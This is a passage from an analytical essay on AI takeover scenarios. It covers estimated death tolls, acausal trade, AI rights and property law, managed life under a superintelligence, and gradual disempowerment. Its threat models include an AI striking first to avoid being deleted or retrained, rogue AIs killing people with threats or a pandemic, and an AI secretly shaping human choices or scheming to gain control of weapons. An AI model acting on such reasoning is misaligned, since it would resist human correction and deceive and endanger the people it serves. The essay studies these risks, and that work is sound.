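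### When the cost stops being tiny

Christiano's fractions describe a patient AI with no rivals. In the races between AIs that he fears most, an AI could lose much more by delaying. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every month, and one stops growing for a month to protect people. When it starts again, its industry is half the size of its rival's, and its share of the total has fallen from a half to a third. Even if their industries doubled only once a year, the pause would reduce its share by about 3%. That is billions of times more than one part in 120 billion, and a small motive to protect people wouldn't come close to outweighing it. If the larger AI could then destroy the smaller one, the AI that paused might lose everything.

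The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to stop together. A commenter under Soares's post argues that AIs would rather divide the universe than fight over it, but adds that they might forget to include humanity in the negotiations. If they did agree, they would again lose almost nothing by pausing, and one AI that cared slightly about humans could compensate all the others for that loss. The danger is greatest if the AIs can't trust each other, or if the race ends before they reach an agreement.

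An impatient AI would also lose more by delaying its plans to spare humans. If it valued the future 1% less with each year of waiting, a month's pause would lose it about one part in 1,200 of that value. Greenblatt starts to worry when a month's delay would lose much more than one part in a million, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.001% a year. Nearly every human investor discounts the future far more steeply than that. He adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from a takeover that took years to bring benefits, and would be more willing to make deals with humans.

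An AI that wasn't yet powerful enough to feel safe might kill people to win, by carrying out threats or releasing a pandemic. A small motive to spare humans wouldn't protect them here, because the AI would lose nearly everything it wanted if it failed. Greenblatt is somewhat reassured by human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of the population. His critics reply that coup leaders need people to rule and trade with, while an AI with robots might not. This seriously weakens the comparison, but Greenblatt also argues more generally that an AI that is gaining power steadily has good reason to avoid mass killing, since it would provoke a response while humans could still make one. Killing 90% of people might also make the AI little safer than killing 30%. But if there are many rogue AIs in different positions, at least one of them is more likely to gain from a massacre.

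Greenblatt adds that an AI could never get round to saving anyone. Companies and governments are bad at pursuing tiny aims unrelated to their main business, even when those aims would take few resources. He thinks a superintelligence would probably manage better.

### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still keep them alive if someone else would give it something in return. In the simplest version of this argument, the AI expects to meet aliens one day, and some of them may value a surviving human civilisation. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens.

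Other versions involve acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. Those bargaining for human survival might be distant aliens or, on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, humans in other branches of history who built a safe AI. Christiano suggests that such humans could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might give up a billionth of its universe in case it was.

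Critics object that the argument works only if the AI takes such reasoning seriously. Soares says that one form of it has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. A reader of Greenblatt's post adds that if humans fail in nearly every branch of history, the few survivors would have very little to offer. Buyers may also want different things, such as a free human civilisation, a frozen sample or a zoo. Stored brain-states would suit the widest range of buyers and take fewer resources to keep, so a seller might put everyone in storage. Greenblatt answers that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that humans considered as bad as death. He may be right, but no one has any evidence about whether bidders exist in other galaxies or what they would want.

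### Estimating the death toll

Greenblatt guessed that after an AI takeover, about 50% of living people would die on average, and humanity would have about a 25% chance of extinction. He also counts someone as dead if the AI alters their mind beyond recognition without consent, or uploads them in a way they would reject after thinking it over. He calls his notes on this low-effort and the subject very speculative.

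His calculation starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare humans, from its own preferences or from trade, and a 20% chance that this motive isn't enough. That makes the chance of a small motive that works 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. He also sees a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, with concern for humans making up over a thousandth of its aims, which lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%. After adjusting slightly for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He estimates that expansion would kill about 30% of people on average.

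He then adds two other causes. The first is that an AI might actively want to kill humans or do something equally bad to them. He puts the chance of mass death from this at 8% and of extinction at 4%. The second is the takeover itself. If expansion didn't wipe everyone out, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The table reconstructs Greenblatt's estimate and changes one input at a time. It treats the three causes as independent and assumes that, as he expects, humanity dies out whenever the AI lacks even a small motive to spare people.

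| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 22% |
| A small motive is 50% likely instead of 85% | 71% | 54% |
| A small motive is 35% likely | 80% | 68% |
| A small motive fails half the time instead of 15% | 61% | 22% |
| The takeover itself kills nobody | 34% | 18% |
| The takeover itself kills half of all people on average | 67% | 22% |
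| No AI actively wants to kill humans | 47% | 19% |

The risk of extinction depends most on the chance that a superintelligence has a small motive to spare humans. If that chance falls by ten percentage points, the risk rises by about nine points. Expected deaths depend just as much on how violent the takeover is. Greenblatt says it could kill most people or almost no one, and admits that he can't narrow this down.

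The 85% depends heavily on trade. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough for its own reasons at about 35%. He gave a 75% chance that others elsewhere would offer it enough in trade, provided that the AI cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original figure. Without trade, only the 35% remains, and the table then gives 80% expected deaths and a 68% chance of extinction. A reader who finds acausal trade unconvincing therefore has reason to be much more pessimistic than Greenblatt. He has since become a little more pessimistic, and now thinks there is about a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity.

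John Clark Levin, another commentator on AI risk, expects either very few deaths or nearly total extermination. He gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die on average.

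These numbers are consistent if the first three percentages cover every possible future and takeover happens only in the first two cases, which add up to 37%. If the middle case kills half of humanity on average, expected deaths are 33% across all futures (29% plus 4%) and 89% given takeover (33 divided by 37). On this reading, the chance of extinction or something close to it given takeover is 78%, about three times Greenblatt's figure.

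Levin's best argument is that people would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and the AI would then either lose or have to exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without mass killing, but too little to mind the deaths that followed. He also thinks societies tend to hold up under attack until their armies, hospitals and power grids fail, after which deaths rise very quickly. This is a good reason to doubt Greenblatt's middle outcomes, although an AI strong enough to put everyone in shelters might not have to kill people to stop them resisting. Levin's comparison with airliner crashes, which he says usually kill either nobody or everyone, is weaker, because the Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population and then subsided.

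His 89% also excludes takeovers in which almost everyone lives. If ten of his 63 percentage points were takeovers of that kind, expected deaths given takeover would fall to 70%. To reach Greenblatt's 50%, 29 of the 63 would have to be. Levin argues mostly about what happens once an AI starts killing people on a large scale, and much less about how often an AI could take power without doing so.

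## Could trade and property law protect people who are less capable?

Successors that care nothing for humans might still leave them alive if humans have something to sell, or own enough legally protected property to live on. Trade is the more familiar hope. Rich countries often buy from poor ones, even when their own workers are more productive at making nearly everything.

### Wages and the price of food

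Economists explain this by comparative advantage, the idea that trade depends on what each side gives up to make something. Suppose a successor can spend an hour making 1,000 units of good A or 100 units of good B, while a human can make one unit of either. The successor is far better at both, but it gives up 10 A for each B it makes, while the human gives up only 1 A. Both therefore gain if she trades each B for between 1 and 10 A. If she gets 5 A for a B, she ends up with five times as much A as she could have made in the same time. The successor saves 36 seconds of work, makes 10 A in that time and has 5 left after giving her the rest.

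Trade can benefit both sides however large the gap in ability, provided their relative costs differ. But this assumes the human can stay alive, which requires land to grow her food. Suppose the successor could get 20 A from the land that feeds her for that hour. If no law protects her, the successor gains 20 A by taking the land and only 5 A by trading with her. Even if she worked for nothing, the B she produced would be worth only 10 A to it.

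Suppose a court would stop the seizure. A human without land still has to buy food, and successors will pay up to 20 A to use the same field. Her wage can't rise above 10 A, so she starves without anyone breaking the law. A human who owns the field can eat what it grows and also sell her own B. Someone earning 10 A would need to own half a field to survive, and someone earning 5 A would need three-quarters.

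Yudkowsky makes the same objection. He says the theorem assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, but a horse's work may not pay for its hay. The theorem also doesn't show that Europeans in America would have gained more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) accept that this can happen, but argue that it depends on what AIs are short of. If they are short of energy, which humans also need, they do better to let people starve. If they are short of computer chips, people don't use up anything scarce. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might then hire humans to look after its servers, pay them with electricity or vaccine formulas, and keep its chips for the primes. In the example, a shortage of chips rather than energy would make the land worth less to the successor. If the land yielded only 2 A,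 a wage of 5 A would easily cover the human's food, and the successor would lose by seizing the land instead of trading.

A shortage of chips probably wouldn't last, though, because AIs would build more chip factories and power stations, which take up land and energy. Salib and Goldstein also expect the gains from trade to grow as AIs become more capable. That is right if the successor improves mainly at making A. If it becomes ten times better at making both goods, it still gives up 10 A to make each B, so the most it would pay the human stays the same. If it also gets ten times as much out of the land, her food now costs 200 A.

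### Ants and horses

People often object that AIs won't trade with humans because "we don't trade with ants". Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning inside pipes or carrying glue to a crack. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a million ants could clear 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. They would eat about 2 kg of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

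Grace thinks people can't make deals with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or what they would give in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. Even a very simple message would help, because people who could offer ants a plate of honey to leave the house wouldn't have to kill them.

AIs can talk to people, so communication wouldn't be an obstacle, and Grace is right that weakness alone doesn't rule out trade. But she concedes that humans may eventually have less to offer AIs than ants could offer humans. Ants are useful because they fit into places that people and their machines can't easily reach, whereas a superintelligence could presumably build a machine for any place a human can go. Humans could still offer to get out of the way, as in the honey example, but the ants in that example have to give up the house.

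Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans to horses instead. Horses could follow instructions, and people fed them in return for their work. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, another page from the online supplement to their book, they say the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910. If the human population fell by the same proportion, over six billion people would die. The horses that remained either still had work or had owners who liked them. Yudkowsky and Soares think even fewer would have survived if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate.

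*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* predicts that a superintelligence would find a better replacement for humans in almost every job. One of its examples is chess, where a human and an AI working together now play worse than the AI alone. It also argues that an AI that wanted a variety of opinions could design minds that differed from each other more than people do. Similarly, Yudkowsky says that someone hoping to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him a cookie can succeed only if Arnault can't buy one for less elsewhere.

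In the example above, suppose successors build a machine that makes B for half an A. Nobody will then pay the human more than half an A for a B, so she does better making A. An hour of her work was worth up to 10 A and is now worth about 1 A, while her food still costs 20 A. She still has a comparative advantage, since she can sell each A for up to two B, but she can't earn enough to feed herself.

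Grace notes that AIs may become very powerful before they can do everything humans do, which would leave people some niche jobs for a while. People could use that time to buy assets, and those who bought enough could live on them after their work was no longer needed. Horses didn't have this option when cars replaced them, because they couldn't own property.

### Living on property

The economist Robin Hanson thinks humans should plan for something like retirement. He asks people to imagine having to leave their country and choose another to retire in. They would want low prices and protection from thieves, and wouldn't look for stupid and sickly locals or study a survey of the locals' values. Once robots are far more capable than people, he expects humans to have few skills to sell and to depend on robots respecting their property. If the robots use the same law among themselves and with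 humans, a human's "retirement income" should buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that people could provide for many of their descendants with modest savings if property rights stayed secure, because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above what people need to survive.

However, it would matter what form people's savings took. If successors learned to get ten times as much from land, the rent on the human's field would rise from 20 A to 200 A an hour. Someone on a fixed income of 20 A would starve, while someone who owned land, or shares in the firms that used it, would probably keep up. Hanson's plan also would not help people who own little besides their labour, unless somebody gave them a share first. Moravec's tax-funded pension would give them an income for as long as the robot companies kept paying.

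A less capable owner could also lose everything lawfully. A successor that understood her much better than she understood it might persuade her to sell her land too cheaply. Trusts that forbid such sales would help. She would also need a court willing to stop her neighbours from building so much industry that its waste heat killed her crops.

### Giving AIs rights

Hanson assumes that humans and robots live under the same laws. Today, an AI system is property, and its owner may delete it. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think this could lead to war with an AI that was about as powerful as humans and had aims its owner didn't share. The company that owned it would want to shut it down and train a better one, and the police would side with the company. The AI would expect this and have reason to strike first. Since humans would retaliate against a limited attack, it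 would try to disempower them permanently.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm), as companies already can. They assign the following payoffs, with the AI's first in each pair.

| | AIs have no rights | AIs have contract, property and tort rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 |
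| Only the AI attacks | 5,000, 0 | 5,000, 0 |
| Only humans attack | 0, 5,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000, 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by staying peaceful.

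A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. Threats of punishment have little effect on an AI that already expects its owner to delete it. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs only a right not to be deleted, while their owners keep most of what they produce. In one version, an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500, which is enough to keep the peace. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could satisfy both sides, because the AI would want more than 1,000 to obey and humans would want more than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone.

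Ordinary contracts are different because they create something new to divide. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each side gets 3 from a sale if both keep their word and 1 if neither does. Without a court, a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing, so neither keeps the bargain. With a court, damages and legal costs leave the cheater and the partner with 2 each, so both sides do better by keeping it. They can then make another sale, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 sales, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

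Peace still depends on what each side expects, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. A side that thinks the other is about to attack should attack too. Let *V* be the value of lasting trade to each side and *q* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is worth *qV* on average, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), so trading is better only if

$$q > \frac{1000}{V-4000}$$

At *V* = 5,001, each side would have to be 99.9% sure that the other would keep the peace, compared with 50% at 6,000 and 17% at 10,000. Large gains from trade therefore make peace much easier, and Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would also signal that humans meant to keep the peace. They cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But the parties in those studies were all human, and none was a thousand times as productive as its partner.

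The model leaves out discounting. More sales can't always make up for it, though Salib and Goldstein say that the parties would generally just need more of them. If a side values each sale 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.0006, or 5,000. With one sale a day, that means discounting the future by about 20% a year, so a fairly patient AI would still prefer to trade. With one sale a month, the AI would have to discount the future by less than about 0.7% a year to prefer trade.

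A bigger problem is that an attack in this model brings a one-time gain, while stolen land keeps producing. In the earlier example, the successor gained 20 A an hour from seizure and 5 A from trade. After 1,667 hours, it would have gained 33,340 A from seizure or 8,335 A from trade, so a longer future makes seizure more attractive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights stop protecting humans if human labour loses its value. The rights also fail to protect people whose labour has some value, but less than the food they eat.

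### Who would enforce the law?

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that their proposal would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI. They think an AI could ignore the losses it would suffer in a war only if its weapons were cheap to make, killed people without damaging anything useful, and let it win before anyone could wreck the factories out of spite. Humans could add to those losses with a "dead hand" system that automatically destroyed things the AI valued after a takeover. These conditions would be hard for an AI of roughly human ability to meet, but a superintelligence might well meet them.

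At first, human courts and police would enforce the contracts. Salib and Goldstein would let courts withdraw rights from an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny AIs any general right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets. This might work as long as humans could shut down a disobedient AI. But trade would probably make the AIs richer than the humans, and human courts might eventually need AIs to enforce their judgments. Humans would then need the successors to have their own reasons for upholding the law.

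Hanson answers that successors also need protection from each other. If a court let one of them take a human's farm, other owners might wonder whether their own property was safe. The weaker successors would have the most reason to worry, especially if there were successors at every level of ability and no obvious place to draw a line. A single superintelligence would have no other successors to reassure. Even if there were many successors, they could easily exclude humans without alarming each other if the weakest successor were far more capable than the most capable human. European settlers in America, for example, enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

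People can keep their property without having political power. Salib and Goldstein point out that American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote in most elections. Few governments tax such groups into ruin, because the governments would lose the benefits of trade. Humans who had nothing to sell wouldn't have this protection.

Successors would gain most from taking human property early on, when humans still owned nearly all the land, mines and power stations, but humans would also be best able to defend it then. Once successors had spread far into space, Earth would matter so little to them that taking human property might not be worth even a small risk of making other owners fear for their own. The danger would be greatest in between, when successors could defeat human police but still wanted what humans owned.

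### Enhanced people under existing law

Property law should protect unenhanced people better if the successors are enhanced humans. Enhanced humans would live under the laws that Bostrom relies on, which already stop a brilliant investor from taking a slow neighbour's house. Nobody would own them or have the right to delete them, so neither side would start with the reason to attack that Salib and Goldstein describe. To exclude unenhanced people from the law, enhanced humans would have to take away rights that most voters held. Salib and Goldstein warn that legal change is slow, which they see as a reason to start early on AI rights, but here the slowness would help the weaker side.

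Trade should also work better with enhanced humans than with a superintelligence, because an enhanced person has only so many hours in a day. Salib and Goldstein describe a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI with enough chips could run another copy of itself instead of hiring anyone. It could also outbid people for the land that grows their food in order to run more copies, while the lawyer eats only about as much as the accountant. Enhanced people could also outbid others for land if they owned machines that used it as productively as an AI would.

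Enhanced people would also want many of the same things as everyone else. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers the worry that other people's richer descendants will outbid ours for homes with a sea view. He notes that this problem is in some ways worse the more alike people are. An enhanced family would probably like a beach house, while an AI may have no use for one. Losing a sea view doesn't threaten survival, but the same bidding could make ordinary homes unaffordable.

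An existing legal order doesn't always protect people who are useful to it, either. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of Portugal, where the Inquisition pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, seized everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. Lenders couldn't recover loans to anyone it imprisoned, and foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones. Portugal lost valuable trade, but the inquisitors kept the property they seized, and the king and nobility could do little to stop them.

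## What would life under a superintelligence's management be like?

People who had nothing left to sell and no court able to protect them would live on whatever terms a superintelligence set. Those terms would depend largely on why it kept them alive. In a zoo, it would keep humans because they interested it. In a reserve, people would run their own affairs inside a fixed boundary. A guardian would rule people for their own good, and a hidden protector would do the same without telling them.

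| Form | For whose sake | What people could decide | What they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoo | The superintelligence's | Little that affects its interest in them | That they are captives |
| Reserve | Either side's | Almost everything inside the boundary | Where the boundary is |
| Guardian | Humans' | Whatever the guardian thinks safe | Who rules them |
| Hidden protector | Humans' | Less than they believe | Possibly nothing |

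In one of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, an omnipotent AI zookeeper keeps only "some humans" around, in Conn's summary, so most people might already have died. In another, a benevolent dictator runs society openly and enforces strict rules. In a third, a "protector god" maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many of them doubt it exists.

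The scenario closest to a reserve is the "gatekeeper", a superintelligence that interferes only as much as needed to stop anyone from building another. People would have plenty of robot helpers slightly less intelligent than themselves, but the gatekeeper would hold back their technology forever. Life would be much the same under an AI that had moved to the asteroids and left guards on Earth to prevent rivals.

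People can feel in control without having any control. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, calls one way this could happen "agenda control" in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. The AI casts no vote but shapes the options that people see. A town council might hold an honest vote on three sites for a school after an AI protecting the town had removed a fourth, without the residents knowing, because it foresaw a flood. Most residents would have preferred that fourth site.

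A superintelligence with selfish aims could use the same method. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock imagines an AI that persuades people it is serving them, so that they build it power stations and chip factories and let it control their weapons. Stock remarks that people are already doing all this, but that is poor evidence of a hidden manager, since companies would build data centres to make money whether or not an AI was scheming. The scenario does show how hard it would be to tell a kind hidden manager from a selfish one, because either would give people comfort and a sense of purpose for as long as that suited its plans.

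People often say that humans might become a superintelligence's pets. A good owner wants a dog to be happy, but also decides what it eats, whether it breeds and when a vet should put it down. Over many generations, people who were fond of dogs bred them to suit human tastes, and some pugs now struggle to breathe. A superintelligence that kept humans as pets for a few thousand years might change them beyond recognition while remaining fond of them.

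### What a weak wish would pay for

If a superintelligence had only a small motive to keep humans, it would probably choose a way that used few resources. By the figures in Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes, keeping a living Earth would take a billionth of the AI's resources, while storing human minds would take a trillionth. So 99.9% of the resources for a living Earth would go to things like oceans, forests and human bodies, which an AI could do without if it only wanted human minds to exist.

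Let *v* be the share of an AI's total values that it places on human minds continuing to exist, and *b* the additional share it places on their living on a healthy Earth. The AI will keep the minds if *v* is more than about 10<sup>−12</sup>, but it will keep Earth for them only if *b* is more than about 10<sup>−9</sup>. Raising *v* doesn't affect whether it keeps Earth, so an AI with a *v* of 10<sup>−3</sup> and a *b* of 10<sup>−10</sup> would carefully protect the minds in storage but still boil the oceans.

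The arrangement that uses the fewest resources might be to store people's minds and never run them, so that no one ever has another thought. Shelters for living people would be better, but probably not generous. One of Greenblatt's readers expects that an AI slightly reluctant to kill people would give them only what they need to stay alive and "plausibly happy". It might also limit births. If eight billion people increased by 1% a year, there would be about 170 trillion after a thousand years, so even a fairly generous keeper would eventually have to set a limit.

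A superintelligence that cared more about people would give them more space and comfort, but it could also take away some of their freedom. One that barely cared would have no reason to stop someone from climbing a cliff without a rope, while one that counted every death as a great loss would stop her and might then ban motorcycles, alcohol and boxing. It would have even more reason to stop people from building a second superintelligence, because the new one could kill everyone.

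If the guardian mainly wanted people to be happy, it might find it easier to change the people than their circumstances. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brains so that they highly approve of it. An AI could therefore care a great deal about human survival, safety and happiness and still ignore what people choose. To protect people's choices, it would have to value them for their own sake, and enough to let people take some risks it could easily prevent.

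### Wikler's argument for ruling ordinary adults

In *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, a chapter in the 2009 book *Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler argues that people already accept a principle that would let a guardian overrule them. Today's adults restrict the liberties of people they judge mentally incompetent, for example by appointing someone else to manage their money, and say that this is for those people's own good. Wikler argues that if most people enhanced their minds, they could use the same reasoning to restrict the liberties of unenhanced adults. A superintelligence could also use it to restrict the liberties of all humans.

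Competence also depends on what a society requires of people. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes Wikler's observation that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem dull to themselves on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. They are no less intelligent than before, but city life is more demanding, and the majority has arranged it to suit people like itself. If successors wrote rental contracts that took an ordinary adult a year to read, someone who had managed her own affairs for decades would no longer be competent to rent a flat.

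The argument also applies to politics. As *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* points out, ordinary adults don't let children vote, and they have built democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Beings that could cooperate in far more sophisticated ways might claim the right to replace those institutions with ones that ordinary adults couldn't understand.

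The usual defence of liberty doesn't clearly rule this out. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that nobody may force a person to do something merely for his own good. But as *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* explains, Mill applied this rule only to "human beings in the maturity of their faculties", and accepted benevolent despotism over people who couldn't yet listen to reason. A superintelligence might think no human has ever reached that maturity.

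Gentzel, in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023), replies that classical liberalism sets a threshold of competence. It allows competent people to restrict incompetent ones, but it doesn't allow the enhanced to restrict ordinary adults, who are competent too. This fits how people treat each other now. A brilliant accountant can't take over her neighbour's finances just because she would manage them far better.

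Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, doubts that people use a fixed threshold of competence to decide when to overrule someone. He argues that in practice they weigh how harmful a decision would be, how much it matters to the person's own values, how seriously overruling it would infringe her autonomy, and how well she can decide. A doctor might let a confused patient refuse a vitamin pill but not an urgent operation. If den Hartogh is right, superior intelligence alone still wouldn't entitle a guardian to overrule everyone about everything. But a superintelligent guardian would foresee more harm than people can, so more decisions would seem too dangerous to leave to them.

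The farm example is a more serious problem for Gentzel. Even if the threshold stays fixed at the ability to manage one's own affairs, people can fall below it when their affairs become more complicated. His reply therefore protects ordinary adults only if successors also leave them a world they can understand. A superintelligence could do that using very little of its resources, by providing a reserve with laws and contracts simple enough for people to follow.

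Mill's reasons against paternalism would weaken under a good enough guardian. According to *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*, he worried that states would abuse their power and misjudge what was good for people. A superintelligence might understand a person's health, finances and marriage better than she did, and have no wish to abuse its power. But she would have no way to check this, and nobody could remove the superintelligence if it turned out to be wrong.

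Many people want to run their own lives, and they would lack that even under an infallible guardian. Suppose a man wants to spend his savings on opening a restaurant, and the guardian is 95% sure it will fail. He may reasonably want to try anyway, and to learn from it if he fails. Most people accept some limits on this, such as seat belt laws, so the value of being free to make bad choices doesn't outweigh every danger. But it gives the guardian good reason to warn the man and then let him open the restaurant.

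A guardian could also help people make better decisions. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) argue in *Autonomy and Enhancement* that improving people's reasoning can increase their autonomy. Parents restrict a child while helping her become an adult who no longer needs them. A guardian that could do the same for humans but kept them dependent would be more like a zookeeper. But a guardian that forced enhancement on people would be overruling them again, and people who accepted enough of it would become successors themselves.

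### Losing control without a takeover

People could also come under an AI's management without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might give up control little by little because each step seemed useful. Economies, states and cultures now mostly serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily underestimate how much this dependence protects them, because nobody has seen a society without it.

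In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people can spend their wages on it. If AIs did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would gain less by making what people want. A firm that kept humans in charge of every decision would probably lose business to faster competitors. In an illustration by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete, so early wage gains could be misleading.

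Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can do to its citizens, but automated forces might remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to countries that live on oil revenue. Those countries need less tax from the public, so they can be less responsive to it. Culture has also depended on humans. Ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities, but AIs could keep such ideas going without human believers.

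Fixing one of these problems could make another worse. A government might tax AI companies and pay everyone a pension, as Moravec imagined. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, while it would have less need of their work. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence the government and public opinion, gaining more freedom to replace people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy, and their income grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After 20 years, they earn about 80% more, but their share of all income has fallen below 1%. They might be pleased with their lives and hardly notice that they had lost control of nearly everything else. In the worst case, AIs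 outbid people for land and energy, or people live like cattle on an industrial farm, in systems they neither understand nor influence.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on the effects of advanced AI, objects that people who own capital would still get income from it after wages had disappeared. They could have AIs invest it for them, and if AIs earned wages too, governments could tax those at more than 50%. He expects this to concentrate power among a few people. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and these leaders would be few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than all humans losing power even though engineers had solved the technical problem of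 alignment.

Davidson is right that the loss of wages doesn't by itself put AIs in charge, but formal ownership doesn't guarantee control. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has almost no say over what it collects or how the money is spent. This is an imperfect example of a quiet loss of power, because one earlier king was executed and another deposed in struggles with Parliament. For someone who owns no shares, the disagreement is mostly about who will manage her, because she loses her influence whether a few billionaires or the AIs end up in charge.

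Davidson also built a version of the argument that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, who increasingly prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the risks. People come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on their own projects, and those who object use fewer AIs and fall behind. The scenario requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Davidson doubts they would stay that way for years if millions of AIs were working on alignment.

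Other critics think Kulveit and colleagues have the politics wrong. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that their feedback loops only make things worse, while real societies also resist. Just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to, people who expect to lose control to AI may strike, ban AI or fight over it long before that happens. His objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it isn't very reassuring, because he expects major social conflict. Resistance would also have to come while governments still needed human workers and soldiers, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run security forces could stop a protest before it started. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* instead questions how well today's institutions serve people. If they serve people worse than Kulveit and colleagues assume, they may be poor at correcting themselves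 even before AI weakens them.

People would need some way to notice the change. Boudreaux suggests watching how often they override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of decision they delegate. These measures are sensible but hard to interpret, because people would also override an AI less often if its recommendations were getting better, just as drivers stop second-guessing a navigation system that is usually right.

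### Would a comfortable managed life be a catastrophe?

Kulveit and colleagues think that permanently losing control would be a catastrophe even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends. thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that people would survive long in such a state. If he is right, a comfortable managed life would be a short stage on the way to extinction. It is harder to say how bad such a life would be if it lasted.

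The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment", according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). AIs could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by taking the main role in deciding humanity's future. Tegmark's benevolent dictator dominates and disenfranchises people but may make it easier for them to get most of what they want. Bales argues that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). People might keep control of what they cared about most, such as whom they married and how they spent their days, without controlling the AI.

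Most people have very little say over the future of civilisation now. A voter in a country of 50 million has almost no effect on national policy. Some 60 million people die every year, many from diseases that a superintelligence could presumably cure. A mother whose child had leukaemia would probably give up her share of humanity's self-government for a cure, and it would be hard to blame her. Davidson goes further, arguing that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent by comparison.

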